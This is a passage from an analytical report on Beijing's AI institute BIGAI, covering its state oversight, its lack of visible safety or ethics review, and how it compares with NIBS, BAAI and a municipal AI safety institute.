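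State documents do not clearly favour either method. The 2017 plan called for "data-driven" models of general AI, which sounds like the approach Zhu rejects, but it also called for AI that is easy to explain and generalises well, both of which BIGAI promises. In 2023, when BIGAI was almost three years old, Beijing adopted measures that funded research on large models and also supported "new paths" to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. City officials may have listened to Zhu, or they may have wanted to back more than one approach.

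This weakens the test somewhat, because a government that pays for large models elsewhere loses little by letting one institute try something different. BIGAI's choice shows that state backing has not forced the institute into the dominant method, but it does not show that Zhu could defy a direct order. BIGAI held to "small data, big tasks" in its July 2026 brochure, well after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's large models gave officials an obvious reason to push for a change.

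State priorities are easier to see in BIGAI's applications. The institute says its technology is used in more than 20 industries, and its examples include the state-owned companies China Telecom, China Tower and China Southern Power Grid. It also plans a large simulator of society, which it associates with a national base for experiments in "intelligent social governance". This work fits the 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy and public administration, but BIGAI could have taken it on simply to gain customers and income, so the fit does not prove that officials ordered it.

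The state most likely sets the goal and Zhu chooses the method. The Beijing Municipal Government's 2023 draft regulation on the innovation centre describes almost exactly this arrangement. Under the draft, world-class new-type institutions were to concentrate on the country's major strategic needs, and "strategic scientists", BIGAI's title for Zhu, would get full control over staff, funds and equipment and the right to decide the technical route. The draft came three years after BIGAI's founding and the city shortened it before adoption, so these clauses are evidence of what officials wanted but may not be binding.

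Zhu's lobbying also suggests limits to his independence, since he has had to argue for the project's importance because other people decide how much support it gets. There is no documented case of officials rejecting a BIGAI research plan, or of Zhu refusing a request from them. Such a disagreement would be much better evidence of who has the final say than years of cooperation.

### Safety and ethics review

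The 2023 draft regulation made each research organisation primarily responsible for its own ethics, while the Commission and other departments would build the wider system. Organisations working on AI would have to set up an ethics review body if their research touched on sensitive areas. BIGAI's work could plausibly count as sensitive, because it builds agents meant to have values of their own and its facilities include a platform for psychological experiments on sight and hearing, which presumably involve human participants.

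We found no ethics committee at BIGAI and no internal or external safety review of Tong Tong or the institute's other systems. BIGAI may have such reviews and keep them private.

BIGAI has published a test for its agents, TongTest, which grades them on five levels and covers vision, language, cognition, movement, learning and values. BIGAI reports that its agent Tong Tong has reached the level of a child of five or six. The test mainly measures ability, and BIGAI designed both the test and Tong Tong. An independent safety review would need outsiders who could choose their own tests and publish bad results.

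BIGAI's brochure also describes a Beijing key laboratory for AI safety and standards, run by three organisations. Its researchers study how to align AI systems with human values and how the law should treat robots' behaviour. They tested large models by attacking them in a 2024 cyber-defence exercise under the Ministry of Public Security, and have supplied expert proposals for AI legislation. The laboratory hopes to become a leading adviser to China's AI regulators. It has published no review of BIGAI's own systems, and its ties to the institute would be a reason to seek a second opinion on any such review.

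## How BIGAI compares with other Beijing institutes

Beijing counts ten new-type research institutions, and BIGAI is very probably one of them. No complete official list has been found, so this inference relies on matching names in the press to the city's totals. Unlike the better-documented institutes, BIGAI is still run by its founder around a single research programme, and it publishes less about who oversees it.

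### The ten institutions

In May 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government gave the total number of new-type institutions in the city but named only the National Institute of Biological Sciences (NIBS). In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *北京何以打造“人工智能第一城”* (2026) counted four in artificial intelligence. *北京全力打造全球人工智能创新高地* (2026), published the same month in Qianxian, the journal of the city's Party committee, named four AI institutes in a passage on new-type institutions: BIGAI, BAAI, the AI for Science Institute and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence.

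The names fit the count, although neither article connects the two. Qianxian's list also ends in 等, which can mean "and others" or just close a list. Huanqiu's *北京:跑出科技创新“加速度”* (2026) calls the ten "world-class" new-type institutions, the title BIGAI uses for itself. BIGAI is therefore very likely one of the ten, but only a list from the Commission could confirm this.

Two more institutes are fairly safe to count among the ten. One is the Chinese Institute for Brain Research. Zhang Xiaohui, a Beijing News reporter, describes it as one of the city's new-type institutions in *“三无”机构如何做出世界级科研？* (2026), and brain science is among the fields the city lists for the ten.

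| Institution | Field | Evidence of membership |
|---|---|---|
| NIBS | Life sciences | The city names it |
| Chinese Institute for Brain Research | Brain science | Press description; matches a field the city lists |
| BAAI | AI | Press description; fits the count of four |
| BIGAI | AI | Its own title; fits the count of four |
| AI for Science Institute | AI for scientific research | Press description; fits the count of four |
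| Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence | AI | Fits the count of four |
| Four others | At least one in quantum technology | Names unknown |

The group is small. China Daily mentioned it alongside 145 national key laboratories and more than 400 municipal ones in the same city.

Many other bodies use the label because the national definition is broad and no single office controls the term. The requirements can be low. Under a 2025 notice from a district of Chongqing, *关于开展北碚区新型研发机构认定工作的通知*, a non-profit can qualify with registered capital of 500,000 yuan, ten research staff, 500 square metres of research space, and a million yuan each in equipment and annual research spending. It must also have earned two million yuan from the market in the previous year. A small testing and technical services firm could meet most of these conditions, though companies need more capital.

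Other Beijing departments also use the term "new-type institution". The city's economy and information technology bureau announced a three-year plan for open-source software that includes building such institutions in that field, according to Yang's (2025) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *北京将实现100个行业大模型落地应用*.

Flexible public funding does not prove membership either. According to Beijing Daily's *10家新型研发机构推动成果产出 “试验田”孵化千亿市值药企* (2026), the city funds six further bodies by lump sum (包干制), including a drug discovery institute and an industrial research institute linked to Tsinghua. Each recipient gets a fixed amount and has wide freedom in how to divide it.

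### Four institutes side by side

The table compares BIGAI with the first institute of its kind, its closest neighbour in AI, and a safety institute under a different city department. "Unknown" means no reliable document found so far settles the point.

| | BIGAI | NIBS | BAAI | Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Late 2020; the Commission promoted it | 2003 or 2005, depending on the source | November 2018, by the Commission and Haidian district | Unknown |
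| Legal form | Unknown; describes itself as non-profit | Unknown | Unknown; non-profit | Unknown |
| Supervising department | Unknown; the Commission is the likeliest | Unknown | Unknown; the Commission is the likeliest | Economy and information technology bureau |
| Leadership | Zhu Songchun, founder and director; council unknown | Deputy directors Shao Feng and Huang Song; director unknown | Council chair Huang Tiejun; president Wang Zhongyuan | Unknown |
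| Funding | Public backing; amount unknown | Long-term city support; amount unknown | City support, with extra money for computing; total unknown | Unknown |
| Research aim | AGI through "small data, big tasks" | Basic biology, later also new drugs | Large open AI models, later also robotics and science | AI safety and governance |
| Ties to companies | Six ventures and joint laboratories; ownership unknown | Ten drug company spin-offs | Company researchers joined its projects; some participants founded or led AI firms | Works with industry on self-regulation; no partners named |

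Details like those missing from the legal row are public for at least one Beijing institute. *Chinese Institute for Brain Research, Beijing* (2021), a profile in English and Chinese on a Beijing government website, gives the brain institute's founding date as 22 March 2018 and its legal form as a public institution with independent legal personality. It also lists seven organisations that built the institute jointly with the city, including Peking University, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Military Sciences. Beijing has therefore used a public institution for this kind of project, though BIGAI's legal form may be different.

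### NIBS and the "three withouts"

NIBS was designed as a state-backed laboratory without the personnel system of a state institute. It has no staffing quota, no administrative ranks and no fixed institutional grade, an arrangement known as the "three withouts" (三无).

Shao Feng, a biochemist who joined NIBS in 2005 after postdoctoral work abroad, told Zhang Xiaohui that the founders wanted young scientists to return to China, start from scratch and become leaders in their fields. An institute without a quota or a rank to fill can give a newcomer a laboratory because the research looks promising. Shao added that this freedom had limits, because the institute helped its young group leaders choose their direction and looked for problems that others had failed to solve for decades.

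Beijing Daily divides the institute's history into two periods. For the first ten years NIBS concentrated on original discoveries and on building a research environment. In the following decade it pushed its results towards drug development and clinical use. It also built 16 shared technical platforms and support centres, so a group leader doesn't have to buy every instrument or hire every specialist. (Beijing Daily dates the founding to 2003 and Beijing News to 2005. The gap may be the time between the decision to create the institute and its opening.)

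Later institutes copied much of this. The brain institute also works under the "three withouts" and relies heavily on shared facilities. One of its teams made a mouse's body transparent and mapped its entire nervous system in three dimensions, which produced 70 terabytes of data. The team used the institute's imaging and computing centres because, according to its leader, Zhao Hu, a single laboratory could hardly have handled so much data. BAAI can choose its own research tasks and decide how to spend its research money.

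BIGAI has some of the same features, including common simulation and computing platforms, and it has kept to an unfashionable line of research. No document found so far shows whether the "three withouts" apply there. At least on paper, NIBS lets many group leaders pursue their own questions in biology, whereas BIGAI needs its teams to contribute parts to one general agent. Institutional freedom therefore gives a BIGAI researcher less room than it gives a NIBS group leader, because Zhu's programme determines which parts are worth building.

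BIGAI has also moved towards industry faster than NIBS, which spent a decade mainly on basic research before it turned to applications. BIGAI was promoting six ventures less than six years after its creation. Software reaches customers faster than drugs do, so this does not necessarily mean that BIGAI has drifted from its mission.

### BAAI and the large-model route

In autumn 2020 Beijing was backing two very different ways of building advanced AI. In October, a month after Zhu's return to China, BAAI began recruiting for what became WuDao (悟道), a series of very large models trained on text and images. Beijing Daily's *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* (2026) describes how BAAI gathered more than a hundred researchers from ten universities, institutes and companies. A city official then approved extra money for BAAI to buy computing power.

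Eight months after the project began, BAAI released WuDao 2.0, which Beijing Daily calls China's first trillion-parameter model and the largest in the world at the time. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers had decided from the beginning to make the results open.

The extra computing money for BAAI shows that officials will add to an institute's funding mid-project when they see an opportunity. There is no record of whether BIGAI has received a similar supplement.

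BAAI has had much more visible influence on companies. Yang Zhilin, who took part in its WuDao project, founded Moonshot AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the world's largest open model when it appeared in July 2026. In 2024 the heads of four Chinese developers of large models, Moonshot, Zhipu, Baichuan and ModelBest, joined BAAI's president on stage at the institute's annual conference.

BAAI brought together people who already had ideas and university posts, gave them a project too large for any one laboratory, and helped them get the computing power for it. Participants then took their skills to other work. BAAI did not create these companies; Zhipu, for instance, grew out of research at Tsinghua, as Qianxian notes. BIGAI's ventures, by contrast, are part of a single plan, in which companies supply or apply pieces of the institute's own technology.

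BAAI's early output also came from a broad network. The Beijing Municipal Government reported in 2021 that BAAI had "assisted in publishing" more than 1,470 papers and obtained 44 invention patents in its first three years. "Assisted" could cover work by university scientists whom BAAI funded, so the paper total is a poor measure of the productivity of BAAI's own staff.

The two institutes also differ in governance. Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor, chairs BAAI's council. BAAI's president is Wang Zhongyuan, who came from the video company Kuaishou and took over in February 2024, according to LabIndex, an online directory of AI laboratories. BAAI thus separates the two posts, as the national design does. Its council might still be weak in practice, but the chair's identity is public, whereas BIGAI has not named a council chair.

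BAAI's research has moved closer to BIGAI's. In June 2025 BAAI announced WuJie (悟界), a series aimed at what it calls "physical AGI", which includes a model for controlling robots, a model of the brain and a world model, which learns to predict how its surroundings change. BAAI is also working with NIBS on gut bacteria and brain waves. Robots and world models are close to BIGAI's own research, although BAAI starts from large trained models and BIGAI starts from an agent's values and its understanding of cause and effect. If BAAI's method produces capable robots first, BIGAI will find it harder to argue that the city needs a separate institute for general agents.

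### US export controls

The United States put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, according to LabIndex. The list names organisations that American officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and the government normally refuses one for many entries. The list does not forbid foreign scientists from attending conferences or discussing published research, but universities and companies often limit contact more than the law requires.

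BAAI had an unusual role in international discussions of AI risk. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommended BAAI as one of the most promising Chinese partners for international cooperation. BAAI had hosted safety sessions at two annual conferences, with foreign speakers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It was also closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of mainly Chinese and Western experts. The first three dialogues produced joint statements expressing strong concern about AI risks and calling for countries to cooperate on them.

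The Wire China, a news magazine, expected the blacklisting to make this cooperation harder. The size of any effect is unknown, because nobody appears to have counted cancelled meetings, lost partners or withdrawn speakers.

No report has turned up of BIGAI being on the US Commerce Department's list, but confirming this requires checking the current list. BAAI's entry does not cover BIGAI merely because the same city backs both. The two names are easy to confuse, so a foreign university or supplier should check the full Chinese name. Even if BIGAI is not listed, it is still subject to the separate US controls on advanced AI chips, which apply to buyers throughout China.

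### A safety institute under another department

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also calls itself a new-type research institution. According to a profile on the Liu Chao Lab's website at Beijing Normal University, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it. If the four institutes in Qianxian's article are the city's four new-type institutions in AI, this institute is not among the ten.

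Its mandate is to build a framework for AI safety and to connect research with industry self-regulation and government oversight. Such an institute might usefully produce a test that companies adopt or advice that a regulator follows. BIGAI's task is to build a general agent. Its safety work, which it does through the key laboratory described in the previous section, is one part of a larger programme.

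An institute's supervisor affects which results are valued. The Commission leads Beijing's development as an international science and technology centre and coordinates the reform of the city's research system, so it has reason to value discoveries and new ways of organising laboratories. The economy bureau deals with industry, and its open-source plan, for example, sets a target of putting 100 industry-specific large models into use. An institute under that bureau has better access to companies and to the officials who guide them, but it may face more pressure to keep safety requirements compatible with growth.

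Having a separate supervisor could also make the safety institute a more credible reviewer of BIGAI's agents than BIGAI's own laboratory. But both departments belong to the same municipal government, which wants Beijing's AI sector to succeed. There is no evidence that the safety institute has examined BIGAI's work.

### Do these institutions perform better?

No independent study has been found that compares Beijing's ten institutions with ordinary state institutes or measures how much they still depend on public money. Cheng, Jia and Hu's research on this type of institution covers policies and how local governments apply them. The available evidence on results comes mostly from the city and the institutes.

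NIBS has the strongest record. It has published 71 papers in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* as the corresponding institution, meaning it took lead responsibility for them. About a third of its 560 graduates have become professors, heads of research teams or similar. Beijing Daily also credits it with ten drug companies, the largest of which, BeiGene, is worth more than 300 billion yuan.

These figures are impressive for an institute in a four-storey building, but they do not isolate the effect of its rules. NIBS also recruited talented scientists and gave them good facilities, and some would have done well elsewhere. A fair test would compare them to researchers with similar records and budgets who returned to ordinary Chinese institutes. BeiGene's value belongs to its shareholders, so it does not show that NIBS can support itself. Measuring how much NIBS depends on each source of funding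 would require several years of accounts that separate city money, national grants and commercial income.

The city's broader figures are even less useful for judging the ten. After describing them, the Beijing Municipal Government reported that research teams in Beijing published more than 340 papers in top journals, including the same three, in 2025, roughly half the national total. That figure covers every university, hospital and institute in the city. NIBS has averaged between three and four such papers a year since 2005, or about 1% of the city's 2025 figure. The government also reported that 13 Beijing institutions rank among the world's top 200 for research, so at least three of those are not among the ten.

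The newer institutes may have helped Beijing stay first in the Nature Index ranking of science cities, but they were founded too late to have put it there. Huanqiu reported that by June 2026 the city had led the ranking for nine years running, so its lead began around 2017, before the city's 2018 measures and before BAAI or BIGAI existed.

Liu Hui, a deputy head of the Commission's institutions division, told Beijing Daily that the city's experiments had given the rest of China a template and influenced how national laboratories operate. Other governments may well have copied the model, but that would not show that it works better. Liu also speaks for the department responsible for setting up these institutions.

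There is even less public evidence for BIGAI. BIGAI reports that its agent Tong Tong was selected as a major achievement at the 2024 Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference in Beijing, and that the city mentioned it in that year's government work report. This recognition shows that officials consider the project a success worth publicizing, but not how Tong Tong performs against agents from other laboratories or what it cost to build.
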